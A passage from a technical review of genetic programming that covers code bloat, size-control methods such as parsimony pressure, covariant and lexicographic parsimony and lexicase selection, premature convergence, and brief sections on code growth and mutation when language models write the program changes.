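The 6-multiplexer has only 65 possible scores, so a population soon runs out of improvements. In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) repeated the experiment on a problem where the score can keep improving by tiny amounts. Programs had to approximate the polynomial $x^6 - 2x^4 + x^2$ at 48 points, and fitness was the average error. Selection and crossover worked as before.

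| Population | Runs | Longest run (generations) | Largest tree (nodes) | Runs with a close fit | Runs in which all programs ever tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | under 10,000 | 15 million | 10 | 0 |
| 500 | 6 | 111,582 | 400 million | 4 | 6 |
| 48 | 11 | 1,000,000 | 397 million | 0 | 8 |

The runs kept improving for far longer than on the multiplexer. Most runs with 4,000 programs improved on their best score more than a thousand times, though by smaller and smaller steps. One run with 48 programs last improved in generation 752,071, with a tree of 13 million nodes. Bloat slowed the search but did not stop it. It is hard to judge how much of the slowdown came from bloat, because improvements also become rarer as the error approaches zero, and Langdon and Banzhaf did not run matching populations of small trees.

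Bloat showed no clear end in the larger populations either. In the longest run with 500 programs, each generation after the last improvement contained on average only 0.38 programs with a worse score. Even so, the average tree doubled in size over the remaining 2,819 generations. Tree size varied without a trend only in a few unsuccessful runs with 48 programs. In one of those runs, the trees shrank to five nodes and stayed that size for a million generations.

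Langdon (2026), in *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, evolved instruction sequences to predict the Mackey-Glass series, a standard chaotic time series. The runs reached 100,000 generations and programs of 4 million instructions, and typically still produced hundreds of improvements in their later stages. As in tree GP, long, fit programs were robust to crossover and mutation, and their entropy fell steadily towards that of the target. But almost none of the individual instructions lost entropy. They moved information between registers, the program's storage locations, so a steady loss at nearly every step cannot explain robustness in linear programs as it does in trees.

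Late improvements do not show that large size is harmless. Huang and colleagues analysed how long a basic form of linear GP takes to reach an optimal program. Their analysis supports keeping programs no larger than necessary and changing several instructions at once, as do their experiments.

### The cost in time, memory and readability

Without shortcuts, the evaluator runs every node on every fitness case, so if the average tree becomes a thousand times larger, a generation takes about a thousand times longer. Memory use grows just as fast. Even at one byte per node, 500 trees of a million nodes each take half a gigabyte, and many systems need twice that because they store parents and children together. In Langdon and Banzhaf's study, seven of the eleven runs with 48 programs ended because a server with 46 gigabytes ran out of memory. The median run in that group took 39 hours on a machine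 running 48 threads.

Failed disruption propagation allows a system to skip much of the work of evaluating fitness. Langdon's later system evaluates a child from the point of change upwards, comparing the old and new values, and stops as soon as they agree in every fitness case. The child then inherits its parent's score. In converged populations of huge trees, this avoids more than 99% of the evaluation work, leaving copying code during crossover as the most time-consuming step. The method requires the fitness cases to stay the same and the code to have no side effects. It makes long runs practical, but most of the work it avoids is on changes that have no effect on the score.

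The resulting programs are close to unreadable. One typical perfect multiplexer from generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which 111 were effective. Langdon's four functions can solve the problem with only 25 nodes, because (AND (OR x z) (NAND x (NAND x y))) is equivalent to (IF x y z). Software can make the evolved programs much shorter by replacing every constant branch with its value. This is safe here because the 64 fitness cases cover every input. If the cases are only a sample, a branch that is constant in all of them may vary on other inputs, and replacing it could change the program's behaviour in use.

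## Limiting program size, and what the limits do to the search

GP users had to deal with bloat long before anyone agreed on its cause. A system can reject children that are too big, penalize large programs during selection, or change crossover so that it produces fewer big children. These methods all work to some extent, but they also change which programs the search is likely to find.

### Hard limits

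The simplest control is a cap on the size or depth of a program. In many systems, if crossover produces a child over the limit, a copy of a parent enters the population instead. This keeps every program within the limit, but Poli and colleagues point out a serious problem. Programs that often produce oversized children are copied unchanged more often than others, so the population fills up with programs just under the limit.

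Suppose the limit is 100 nodes, a child over the limit is replaced by a copy of its parent, and one crossover in five leaves the child with its parent's score. If all the children of a 30-node program fit, 20% of them have its score. If a 95-node program has the same score but half its children are too big, 60% of them end up with that score, because half are replaced by copies and a fifth of the rest keep the score after crossover. The limit gives large programs the kind of advantage that the protection theory attributes to introns.

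A limit also affects the shape of programs. Under a depth limit, populations fill up with bushy trees in which most branches reach the maximum depth. A tree at the maximum depth can still grow by filling in its shorter branches, and with two-argument functions, a ten-level tree can hold up to 1,023 nodes. Under a size limit, programs tend to be stringy and close to the maximum size.

The remedy is to stop returning the parent when a child is too large. The system can instead admit the oversized child with a fitness of 0, so that selection removes it a generation later, or it can retry the crossover at new points in the same parents or with new parents. The first option wastes a place in the population and the second requires extra crossovers, but neither gives an advantage to programs near the limit.

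The limit must also leave room for a solution. Poli and colleagues suggest estimating the size of the smallest possible solution and adding 50% to 200%. For the 6-multiplexer, this would give a limit of 15 to 30 nodes with IF, based on the ten-node solution, and 38 to 75 with Langdon's four functions, based on the 25-node solution. On a problem nobody has solved, the estimate is largely a guess, so finding a good limit may take trial and error. Silva and Costa, among others, have proposed ways to adjust the limit during the run.

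### A fixed charge per node

Parsimony pressure lowers a program's chance of selection because of its size. In its usual form, the system subtracts a fixed amount of fitness for each node:

$$g(x) = f(x) - c\,\ell(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the original fitness of program $x$, $\ell(x)$ is its size, and $c$ is the parsimony coefficient. Selection uses $g$, but $f$ still determines whether a program has solved the problem. One extra point of fitness offsets $1/c$ extra nodes.

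Four of the multiplexer programs from the first section show how much depends on this rate:

| Program | Size | Fitness | Adjusted, c = 1 | Adjusted, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d0 | 1 | 40 | 39 | 37 |
| (IF a1 d2 d0) | 4 | 48 | 44 | 36 |
| (IF a1 (IF a0 d3 d2) d0) | 7 | 56 | 49 | 35 |
| the ten-node solution | 10 | 64 | 54 | 34 |

The correct program still ranks first when c is 1, but when c is 3 it ranks last and the bare leaf ranks first. The order reverses at c = 8/3, where all four programs tie. Poli and colleagues warn that if c is too large, the original fitness has almost no effect on GP, which converges on extremely small, useless programs.

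No value of c is safe in general, because a good c depends on the problem, the primitives and the other settings. With Langdon's functions, the 25-node solution scores worse than the bare leaf as soon as c exceeds 1. So a c of 2 works with one function set and ruins the search with another, even on the same task with the same fitness cases.

If c is too small, programs still bloat wildly. The smallest c that works depends on how often programs tie. On the multiplexer with tournament selection, even a tiny c has some effect, because many programs have equal scores and the size penalty then decides which one wins. On a problem like Langdon and Banzhaf's polynomial, where scores can differ by minute amounts, a trivial improvement in score can outweigh the penalty for thousands of extra nodes.

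Zhang and Mühlenbein found in 1995 that adjusting the size-penalty coefficient c in every generation has some benefits, but most systems keep it constant. A constant c only partially controls average program size, because the fitness gained from an extra node changes during a run. Iba and colleagues avoided choosing c by using a fitness function that adds the number of bits needed to encode the program to the number needed to encode its errors.

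### Deriving the charge from Price's theorem

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, showed how to calculate the parsimony coefficient c so that the average program size stays constant. They started from the size evolution equation, in which the expected mean size of the next generation equals the expected size of a selected parent.

Let $\ell_i$ be the size of program i in a population of N, $\mu$ the current mean size, and $p_i$ the probability that one act of selection picks program i. Define $w_i = N p_i$, which is above 1 for programs that selection favours and below 1 for the others, with an average of exactly 1. The expected change in mean size is then

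$$E[\Delta\mu] = \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i - \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i - \mu = \mathrm{Cov}(\ell, w).$$

This is a form of Price's theorem from population genetics, which relates the change in the average of any trait to the covariance between that trait and reproductive success. The full theorem has a second term for differences between parents and offspring, but with symmetric crossover that term is zero in expectation.

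Now suppose the system uses fitness-proportional selection, in which a program's chance of being picked is its share of the population's total fitness. Then $w_i = f_i/\bar f$, where $\bar f$ is the mean fitness. Replacing $f$ with the adjusted fitness $f - c\,\ell$ gives

$$E[\Delta\mu] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f) - c\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{\bar f - c\,\mu}.$$

The expected change is zero when the numerator is zero, that is, when

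$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

Suppose three programs have sizes 10, 20 and 30 and fitness 4, 7 and 7. Their mean size is 20 and their mean fitness is 6. Without a penalty on size, the expected size of a selected parent is (10 × 4 + 20 × 7 + 30 × 7) / 18, or about 21.7, so the mean program size would be expected to grow.

The coefficient c is the covariance of size and fitness divided by the variance of size. The covariance is the average, over all programs, of the deviation from the mean size times the deviation from the mean fitness, which is (20 + 0 + 10) / 3 = 10. The variance of size is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3, about 66.7, so c is 0.15. The adjusted fitness values are 2.5, 4 and 2.5, and the expected size of a parent is (10 × 2.5 + 20 × 4 + 30 × 2.5) / 9 = 20, as intended.

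The size penalty has also changed the ranking. The 30-node program used to tie for first place and now ties for last, which seems reasonable because it is longer than the 20-node program and no better.

It looks less reasonable if the fitness values are 4, 6 and 8. The covariance is now 40/3, c is 0.2, and all three programs have an adjusted fitness of 2. Size is under control, but selection has become random, so the program that scores 8 has no advantage over the one that scores 4.

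This happens because Cov(ℓ, f)/Var(ℓ) is the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size, and the penalty subtracts that slope times the program's size. If r is the correlation between size and fitness, the adjusted values keep a fraction $1 - r^2$ of the original variance in fitness. The penalty removes 75% of the variance in the first example and all of it in the second. The loss is greatest when longer programs really are better, which is often true early in a run.

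A different formula would not entirely solve this problem. With programs of 10, 20 and 30 nodes, the expected size of a parent is 20 only if selection picks the 10-node and 30-node programs equally often. Any method that holds the mean size constant here must therefore select the best and worst programs equally often, and can favour only the 20-node program.

The formula is also exact only for fitness-proportional selection. For example, four programs with sizes 10, 10, 10 and 50 and fitness 5, 2, 2 and 7 have a mean size of 20. Here c is 0.1, and the adjusted fitness values are 4, 1, 1 and 2. Fitness-proportional selection on these values keeps the expected mean size at 20, but tournaments of two raise it to 22.5 because they use only the order of the values.

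If growth is useful, the designer can let the mean follow a target instead. Setting the expected change equal to $\gamma - \mu$, where $\gamma$ is the desired mean size in the next generation, and solving for c gives

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f) - (\gamma-\mu)\,\bar f}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell) - (\gamma-\mu)\,\mu}.$$

For a target of 21 in the first example, c falls from 0.15 to about 0.086.

In Poli and colleagues' runs of 500 generations on the 6-multiplexer, the mean size followed a constant target of 150 nodes, a target that rose by one node per generation, and one that went up and down between 100 and 200. When they used the simple formula without a target, the mean drifted somewhat but did not grow out of control. Poli and McPhee (2014), in *Parsimony pressure made easy*, also report tight control with targets that rise in some phases of a run and fall in others. These results are strong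 evidence that the method controls size, but not that it helps the search find better programs. That depends on choosing a target that allows programs large enough to solve the problem.

### Removing large programs at random

Poli's Tarpeian method controls program size without penalizing each node. In each generation, the system picks some of the longer-than-average programs at random and sets their fitness to 0, so they cannot become parents. The designer adjusts the pressure against long programs by changing how often the system rejects them. Because the system doesn't have to run the rejected programs, which are among the longest, the method saves considerable time.

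In the example with fitness 4, 6 and 8, only the 30-node program is longer than average. The expected parent size is 16 if the system rejects that program and about 22.2 if it doesn't, so rejecting it about 36% of the time keeps the expected size at 20. The three programs' chances of selection are then about 29%, 43% and 29%. Keeping the expected size at 20 requires equal chances for the best and worst programs, but this method also favours the middle one, which the covariant penalty does not.

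Random rejection also discards good programs. In more than a third of generations, this population would lose its best program before that program's fitness was measured. The designer also has to choose the rejection rate, although Poli (2010), in *Covariant Tarpeian Method for Bloat Control in Genetic Programming*, derived a way to set the method's parameters during the run. The mean size can then stay constant or follow a schedule, as with the covariant penalty.

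### Ranking size below fitness, or beside it

Lexicographic parsimony pressure, which Sean Luke and Liviu Panait introduced in 2002, needs no coefficient. The system compares two programs by fitness and picks the smaller one only if they tie, so a small program can never beat a fitter one.

The method limits program size only when programs tie on fitness, so it has more effect on the multiplexer, where ties are common, than on a problem with finely graded errors. It also restricts how the search moves among equally good programs, because it favours the shorter of two programs with the same score. Changes that add length without affecting the score are a large part of bloat, but they can also make a later improvement possible.

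Pareto methods treat fitness and size as two objectives. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The system keeps the programs that no other program dominates. The four multiplexer programs in the table above would all survive, since each longer one also scores higher. This gives the designer a choice of compromises between accuracy and length. No single value of c would have given that choice, because the solution is best when c is below 8/3 and the bare leaf is best when c is above it. The drawback is that very short, poor programs always take up part of the population.

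### Changing crossover

Some methods change how the system makes children and leave selection unchanged. In size-fair crossover, the system cuts a random branch from the first parent, as usual, and measures it. It then limits the choice of replacement from the second parent to branches that are not much bigger. This limit directly counteracts removal bias.

The restriction also blocks some useful changes. In the successful crossover in the first section, a four-node branch replaced a single leaf and raised the score from 48 to 56. A strict size-fair rule would have forbidden that swap. Since most nodes are leaves, most cuts under such a rule can only exchange very small pieces of code.

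Several mutation operators limit growth in a similar way. Kinnear designed one that prevents a child from being more than 15% deeper than its parent. Kinnear's hoist mutation replaces a branch with a smaller part of itself, and Angeline's shrink mutation replaces a branch with a single leaf. Hoist and shrink mutation can only remove code, so a system needs other operators to add it.

Operator equalisation, which Dignum and Poli proposed in 2008 based on their crossover bias theory, controls the whole distribution of program sizes. The system divides the possible sizes into ranges and sets a target number of programs for each. A child may enter the population only if there is still room in its range. The system discards other children, so filling a generation takes more crossovers than usual. A distribution fixed at sizes too small for the solution would keep it out, so later versions change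 the targets during the run according to which sizes have the fittest programs.

### What the mathematics says about speed

All of this assumes that bloat slows the search enough to be worth preventing. That assumption can be checked by proof for a few very simple systems. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) analyses the (1+1) GP, an algorithm that keeps only one program. In each step it makes a changed copy, which replaces the original unless the copy is worse. A change inserts, deletes or substitutes a leaf, each with equal probability. One version of the algorithm makes a single change per step, and another makes a random number of changes, with an average of two.

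Their two test problems calculate fitness from a tree's leaves, without running the tree as a program. Each leaf is one of n variables, $x_1$ to $x_n$, or the negation of one, and the tree's fitness is the number of variables that count as expressed. In MAJORITY, a variable is expressed if it appears at least once and at least as often as its negation. In ORDER, it is expressed if it appears before its negation when the leaves are read from left to right. A tree with the leaves $x_1$, not-$x_1$, not-$x_1$ expresses $x_1$ in ORDER but not in MAJORITY.

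The table below gives the expected number of steps to express all n variables, up to constant factors. T is the number of leaves in the starting tree.

| Problem | With lexicographic parsimony | Without size control |
|---|---|---|
| ORDER | T + n log n | at most n times the largest tree size in the run |
| MAJORITY | T + n log n | at least T + n log n, at most T log T + n (log n)³ |

On MAJORITY, the bounds in the two columns are so close that bloat can slow the search by at most some logarithmic factors. Doerr and colleagues show that with a single variable, the search without size control takes at least on the order of T log T steps, so parsimony does save time there. In *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019) list whether it does so in general as an open problem. On ORDER, the bound without size control depends on how large the tree gets,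 and nobody had found a limit on that size when they wrote their review.

These bounds count steps, not time, so they leave out one of the main costs of bloat.

Lissovoi and Oliveto also describe an algorithm that accepts only strict improvements. It works well on ORDER, where a single insertion can always express another variable. With one change per step, the tree gains at most n leaves in the whole run. On MAJORITY, the same rule can trap the search. If the tree contains one $x_1$ and three copies of its negation, adding one more $x_1$ doesn't change the fitness, so the algorithm rejects it. With lexicographic parsimony, the algorithm escapes by removing the surplus negations, because each removal makes the tree smaller.

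Timo Kötzing and colleagues then constructed one variant of MAJORITY on which size control makes the search fail and another on which the search needs it to succeed. In the first, a variable must outnumber its negation by some margin, for example two. Without size control, the number of copies of a variable rises and falls at random until it reaches the margin, and the search succeeds in polynomial expected time. With lexicographic parsimony and one change per step, the search very probably fails. The first extra copy makes the tree longer without raising its fitness, so the algorithm discards it before adding the second.

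In the second variant, a variable must appear more than twice as often as its negation to be expressed, and further copies of an expressed variable add a small bonus. One copy with no negations scores 1.5 points, two score 1.75, and three score 1.875. Without size control, the tree keeps growing because extra copies raise the score. Leaves of the unexpressed variables then accumulate faster than the algorithm deletes them. Because the algorithm adds variables and negations equally often, a two-to-one majority becomes less and less likely as these leaves accumulate. With high probability, a fixed fraction of the variables is never expressed. Lexicographic parsimony solves the problem by removing useless leaves until one insertion is enough to express a missing variable.

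These problems are artificial, and a search with one program and no crossover differs greatly from ordinary GP, but the results prove that no rule for controlling size is best for every problem. Kötzing and colleagues also found a system that solves both variants efficiently. It combines lexicographic parsimony with a population, a crossover that joins whole trees, and a local search that removes redundant leaves. Joining trees can supply several copies of a variable at once, which single insertions under parsimony cannot do.

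### Code growth when a language model writes the changes

In LLM-driven program evolution, a large language model writes the altered programs. The size evolution equation does not apply, because nothing ensures that the model's rewrites leave the average program size unchanged. Programs could therefore grow even without selection.

van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, studied growth in systems that use language models to design optimisation algorithms. They examined LLaMEA, which evolves complete algorithms, a variant of LLaMEA that also tunes their parameters, and EoH, which evolves smaller heuristic functions. The three tasks were continuous optimisation, packing items into bins as they arrive, and finding short round trips between cities. For each program, they recorded its score, its parents and a set of measurements of its code, including its number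 of lexical tokens (names, symbols and numbers).

Programs tended to become more complex with repeated prompting, and the added complexity sometimes made them perform worse. This resembles bloat, but van Stein and colleagues do not claim that all the growth was useless. Their comparison does not separate growth caused by the model's tendencies from growth caused by selection.

SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which coding agents repeatedly extend their own earlier solutions, gives some evidence about the model's tendencies, although it has no population of competing programs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, reports that the benchmark's two measures of degradation, verbosity and structural erosion, rose in most sequences of extensions. Explicit instructions to write good code lowered the starting level of both but did not affect how fast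 they rose. Some growth is unavoidable when an agent has to add features, but the rise in verbosity suggests that new features were not the only cause.

If this also holds in evolutionary systems, asking for concise code in the prompt would delay growth but not stop it. Most of the selection methods above would still work, because they need only a score and a size, and size can be measured in tokens instead of nodes. Size-fair crossover would not, because the system does not control which code the model replaces or how much it writes.

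Kadam also tested ten techniques for improving code on four models, and the results favour choosing among several programs over giving instructions about quality. With a single call to the model, such instructions increased the number of issues found by a static analyser, a program that checks code without running it, and left complexity almost unchanged. With equal numbers of calls, generating several programs and keeping the one that a ranker preferred matched or beat prompting, planning, self-refinement, a reviewing agent and retrieval of examples in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons, on measures that the ranker did not optimise. Because the ranker gave weight to the analyser's results, correctness on hidden tests fell on two of the models as the number of programs to choose from increased.

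## How a population loses the variety it needs

Selection copies the better programs and drops the rest, so by itself it can only reduce the number of different programs in a population. Crossover and mutation add new ones. Premature convergence happens when selection removes variety faster than crossover and mutation restore it, so that the programs become nearly alike before any of them is good. After that, crossover mostly exchanges code between similar programs, and the search stalls.

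Convergence is harmless if the population converges on a correct program, as in Langdon's long multiplexer runs, where the programs converged in function after solving the problem. Any search has to concentrate on its better candidates at some point, but tournament selection can do so too early, within a few generations.

### How fast one program takes over

Suppose there is no crossover or mutation, and each place in the next generation goes to a copy of the winner of one tournament. Let $P_t$ be the share of the population that consists of copies of the best program in generation t. A tournament of size k produces a different winner only if all k draws miss the best program, which has probability $(1-P_t)^k$. The expected share of all other programs in the next generation is therefore

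$$1-P_{t+1} = (1-P_t)^k.$$

Applying this rule t times gives

$$1-P_t = (1-P_0)^{k^t}.$$

The exponent $k^t$ itself grows exponentially, so the takeover is very fast. If a population of 500 starts with a single copy of the best program, its expected share is as follows:

| Generation | Tournaments of 7 | Tournaments of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.6% |
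| 4 | 99% | 3.2% |

With tournaments of two, the best program needs eight generations to reach 40% and eleven to reach 98%. In general, the expected number of other programs in a population of N falls to one after about

$$t \approx \frac{\ln N + \ln \ln N}{\ln k}$$

generations. This takeover time is 4.1 generations for a population of 500 with tournaments of seven, and 5.5 for a population of 5,000. Ten times as many programs therefore delay the takeover by less than a generation and a half, while reducing k from seven to two delays it by more than seven.

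These figures are approximate because they treat the expected share in each generation as the actual share. In a real run, a single copy of the best program can disappear by bad luck. With tournaments of two, it has a 13.5% chance of winning none of the first 500 tournaments, but with tournaments of seven the chance is below 0.1%.

Tournament selection uses only the order of the scores, so programs with even a small early advantage can replace others that would have been easier to improve.

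### Why trees converge from the root down

Crossover slows the takeover because most children are not exact copies of a parent, but it does much less to preserve variety at the top of the tree. A child gets its root from the first parent unless the cut falls at the root, and in a tree of 31 nodes, only one of the 31 possible cuts does. Roots therefore pass from parent to child almost as if there were no crossover.

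Cuts near the root also tend to do more damage than deeper ones, so selection removes more of the children they produce. The surviving children therefore tend to keep their parents' upper nodes and differ lower down.

In *Analysis of genetic diversity through population history* (1999), McPhee and Hopper measured how much of the starting population's code survives a GP run. They gave every node in the starting population a unique number, which crossover copied along with the node. They ran GP 20 times on each of four problems, with 500 programs, tournaments of ten, no mutation and the equivalent of 50 generations. Of an estimated 3,128 nodes in the starting population, an average of only 24 had any copies left at the end. Those nodes came from about six of the 500 starting programs. In one run, all the code in the final population came from a single starting program.

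They also traced each final program back through the parents that had supplied its root. In 72 of the 80 runs, all 500 lines led to the same starting program. The most recent ancestor shared by all the lines was, on average, the 8,102nd program created, around generation 16. Its position varied widely, and in one run it was the second child produced. At every position in the top four levels, more than 60% of the final programs on average still had that ancestor's node. These results fit Soule and Heckendorn's remark that nodes near the root become effectively fixed early in a run.

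McPhee and Hopper suspect two causes. One is hitchhiking, the process that Tackett used to explain the spread of introns. When selection spreads a program's good root, it also spreads any mistakes attached to it. The other is chance, since crossover cannot bring back a node whose last copy has disappeared. But if parents were chosen purely at random, a population of 500 would typically take hundreds of generations to descend entirely from one program, so chance alone can hardly explain why this happened in fewer than 50.

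Only 15 of the 80 runs found an optimal solution, and McPhee and Hopper conclude that most of the convergence was premature. Their evidence is indirect, because they had no matching runs in which the population kept its variety. In principle, crossover can still build any tree as long as every primitive survives somewhere in the population. Even that condition failed in two runs on a polynomial, where only ten of the original nodes had copies left. Four of the eight functions had disappeared and could not return without mutation.

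Doubling the population did little to preserve variety. In five runs with 1,000 programs on the same polynomial, 9.0 starting programs on average left code in the final population, compared with 6.4 in the runs with 500. The share of starting programs that left code therefore fell from 1.3% to 0.9%. Five runs are a small sample, but the result agrees with the takeover formula, which depends on population size only through its logarithm.

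### The MAX problem

Chris Gathercole and Peter Ross introduced a problem in 1996 that shows how a fixed root can trap a population. The task is to build a tree of limited depth that produces the largest possible number from addition, multiplication and the constant 0.5. There are no inputs, and the best tree is easy to work out. It adds near the leaves, because 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 while 0.5 × 0.5 is only 0.25, and multiplies once the branches are worth more than 2. If the limit allows seven levels of functions, the best values from the bottom level to the top are 1, 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion.

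Suppose that a program with addition at its root spread through the population early in the run, and that evolution has since perfected everything below the root. Every program then has a value of 65,536 + 65,536 = 131,072. Changing the root to multiplication would make it 32,768 times better, but crossover replaces whole branches and cannot change one function in place. It can replace the root only by cutting there, which makes a branch of the second parent the entire child.

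That branch is at least one level shallower than a full tree, so the child's value is at most 65,536. This is half the value of every other program, so the child loses any tournament that includes one of them. If it survived, its root would multiply two branches with a value of 256 each. One more crossover could replace one of them with a branch whose value is 65,536, raising the program's value to almost 17 million.

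The wrong root matters mainly because tree depth is limited. Without the limit, crossover could keep increasing the value indefinitely by inserting large branches further down. A limit that prevents bloat can therefore also prevent the population from working around an early mistake. Although MAX was the easiest of McPhee and Hopper's four problems, 12 of the 20 runs with a depth limit of seven missed the optimum.

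McPhee and Hopper suggest using point mutation to change the root directly from addition to multiplication, but at the usual rate this would be slow. A full tree with seven levels of functions has 255 nodes. If 1% of the 500 children in each generation come from changing one random node, a mutation hits a root about once in 51 generations, which is as long as a typical run.

### Measuring variety

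A population can have a great variety of code and very little variety of behaviour. The simplest measure, which Koza called variety, counts the different trees. Take these four programs for the 6-multiplexer:

| Program | Fitness |
|---|---|
| (IF a1 d2 d0) | 48 |
| (IF a1 d2 (NOT (NOT d0))) | 48 |
| (AND a1 (IF a0 d3 d2)) | 48 |
| d0 | 40 |

There are four different trees but only three different behaviours, because the double negation in the second program changes nothing. There are only two different scores. Bloat makes the number of different trees a particularly misleading measure of variety, because two programs that differ only inside an intron count as different trees.

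Finer measures of variety in code compare the trees piece by piece. An edit distance overlays two trees from the root and counts the positions where their nodes differ. Some versions give more weight to differences near the root, where crossover has the most trouble making changes. McPhee and Hopper's node numbers measure ancestry, so two identical nodes count as different if they descend from different nodes in the starting population.

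On the behavioural side, Justinian Rosca used the entropy of the scores. If a fraction $p_j$ of the population has the j-th score, the entropy is

$$-\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

The entropy of the scores is zero when all programs tie and highest when the population is spread evenly over many scores. For the four programs above, it is 0.81 bits. It indicates how much information is available to selection, but it misses some useful variety, since the first and third programs have the same score even though they solve different cases.

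The evidence that any of these measures predicts success is less clear than the frequent warnings about lost diversity suggest. *Diversity in Genetic Programming* (Burke, Gustafson and Kendall, 2004) applied several measures to standard problems and found that the correlation between diversity and fitness varied. An earlier paper by Burke, Gustafson and colleagues, *Advanced Population Diversity Measures in Genetic Programming*, found that successful runs on three problems tended to converge to a similar structure while keeping a high diversity of fitness. The problems were guiding a simulated ant along a food trail, fitting a curve, and checking whether five bits contain an even number of ones.

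This suggests that structural convergence is not bad in itself. It may even help, because crossover between similar trees is more likely to exchange branches that do similar jobs. However, the results are correlations, so the direction of cause is uncertain. A wide spread of scores could help a population improve, but ongoing improvement also produces a wide spread.

### Islands and age layers

Dividing the population into islands can slow the takeover. Each island selects parents only among its own programs, and a few programs occasionally migrate to other islands. A small island converges even sooner than a large population. With 50 programs and tournaments of seven, the takeover time is about 2.7 generations. But different islands can converge on different programs, so variety lost on one island may survive elsewhere in the population.

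McPhee and Hopper expected islands to help with the problem of fixed roots, though they did not test this. Each island would settle on its own root structure, and migration would then bring together programs with different roots and similar fitness. Both structures might survive long enough to exchange useful code. The risk, according to the takeover formula, is that a migrant fitter than everything on its new island can take over in about three generations. If good programs migrate that often, the islands behave much like a single population.

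A simpler idea is to replace part of a converged population with new random programs. Koza called a version of this "decimation". The new programs increase diversity by almost any measure, but McPhee and Hopper doubted that the effect would last. Random programs are rarely any good, so those added after 30 generations would lose nearly every tournament before their descendants had time to improve.

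Greg Hornby's age-layered population structure (ALPS), published in 2006, protects newcomers from this competition. A program's age counts from the creation of its oldest random ancestor, so a child of an old program is old from the start. The population is divided into layers with increasing age limits, and programs compete only within their layer. A program that exceeds its layer's age limit moves up if it can replace a program in the next layer; otherwise, the system discards it. At regular intervals, the system refills the lowest layer with random programs.

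As a result, a new root structure has some time to develop before it competes with the best programs of the run. In Hornby's own test, on an antenna design problem, ALPS found better designs than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. The test did not use program trees, so it is stronger evidence for protecting new candidates in general than for any particular benefit to GP. A drawback of ALPS is that it keeps using evaluations on young programs, most of which never lead to anything.

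### Selecting programs that solve different cases

The other main group of remedies changes what counts as a good parent. (Novelty search goes furthest in this direction by rewarding unfamiliar behaviour and ignoring fitness altogether.) Fitness sharing, which came from genetic algorithms on bit strings, lowers a program's fitness when many others are similar to it:

$$f'_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j s(d_{ij})}$$

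Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between programs i and j, and $s$ falls from 1 for identical programs to 0 at a distance the designer chooses. Ten identical programs each get at most a tenth of their original fitness. The method needs the distance between every pair of programs, or 124,750 comparisons in a population of 500. It also has all the problems of measuring variety.

Implicit fitness sharing avoids distances by dividing the credit for each fitness case equally among the programs that solve it. A case that only one program solves is worth a full point to that program, and a case that all 500 solve is worth 1/500 to each. Consider three programs and four fitness cases:

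| Program | Cases solved | Plain score | Shared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A still has the highest score, so it wins most tournaments and multiplies, but its score falls as the number of copies grows. In a population with eight copies of A and one each of B and C, A's shared score is 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/8, or about 0.35, while C's is still 1. C now beats every other program, so A cannot take over completely while C survives.

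But C has to survive the first few generations. When the population contains just one copy of each program, A wins 94% of tournaments of size seven that use the shared scores.

Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, does not add up the scores at all. To choose one parent, the system does the following:

1. Put the fitness cases in random order, and start with the whole population as candidates.
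2. Take the first case and keep only the candidates that do best on it.
3. Repeat step 2 with the next case until one candidate is left or the cases run out.
4. If several candidates are left, pick one of them at random.

If case 4 comes first, only C solves it, and C becomes the parent. If case 3 comes first, A does. If case 1 or 2 comes first, A and B both remain. Case 4 cannot separate them because neither solves it, so A wins as soon as case 3 comes up. The chances of selection are therefore:

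| Program | Tournament of 7, plain score | Lexicase |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94.1% | 75% |
| B | 5.8% | 0% |
| C | 0.05% | 25% |

C has the lowest total but solves a case no other program solves, so lexicase selects it a quarter of the time. B has a higher total but never becomes a parent, because A solves everything B solves. These chances do not depend on the number of copies of each program. Even if A makes up 99% of the population, C still becomes a parent a quarter of the time as long as one copy exists, so the takeover that the tournament formula describes cannot happen here.

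In 2015, Thomas Helmuth and Spector compared lexicase with tournaments of seven and with implicit fitness sharing on 29 beginners' programming exercises. Each method had 100 runs per exercise. On one exercise that included replacing spaces in a text with line breaks, lexicase succeeded in about half of the runs and tournaments in fewer than a tenth. The gap was also large on some other exercises. On finding the smallest of four numbers, however, implicit sharing did best and lexicase was only slightly ahead of tournaments. On several exercises, none of the three methods succeeded.

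Success rates alone do not show that variety causes the improvement, because lexicase also changes which programs count as good. The method needs a separate result for each fitness case, and it works best when different cases test different abilities. When the results are finely graded errors, one program is usually better than all others on the first case by a tiny amount, so the remaining cases have no effect. A later version therefore keeps every candidate whose error is close enough to the best.

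### When a language model does the mutating

These remedies limit how much variety selection removes, and they rely on crossover and mutation to supply new forms. That supply may be poor when a language model writes the mutations. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested this in *Mutation Without Variation* by removing selection. They asked a model to mutate a program, then to mutate the result, and repeated this until they had a chain of 300 accepted mutations. The system accepted every valid program, so only the model determined where the chain went.

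The programs controlled an agent on a grid and were written in a small language with conditionals, loops, sensor tests and movements. Gurkan and colleagues also recorded each program's skeleton, which keeps the control flow but replaces each detail with its type. Changing a right turn to a left turn, or a test for a hazard to a test for a wall, gives a new program with the same skeleton.

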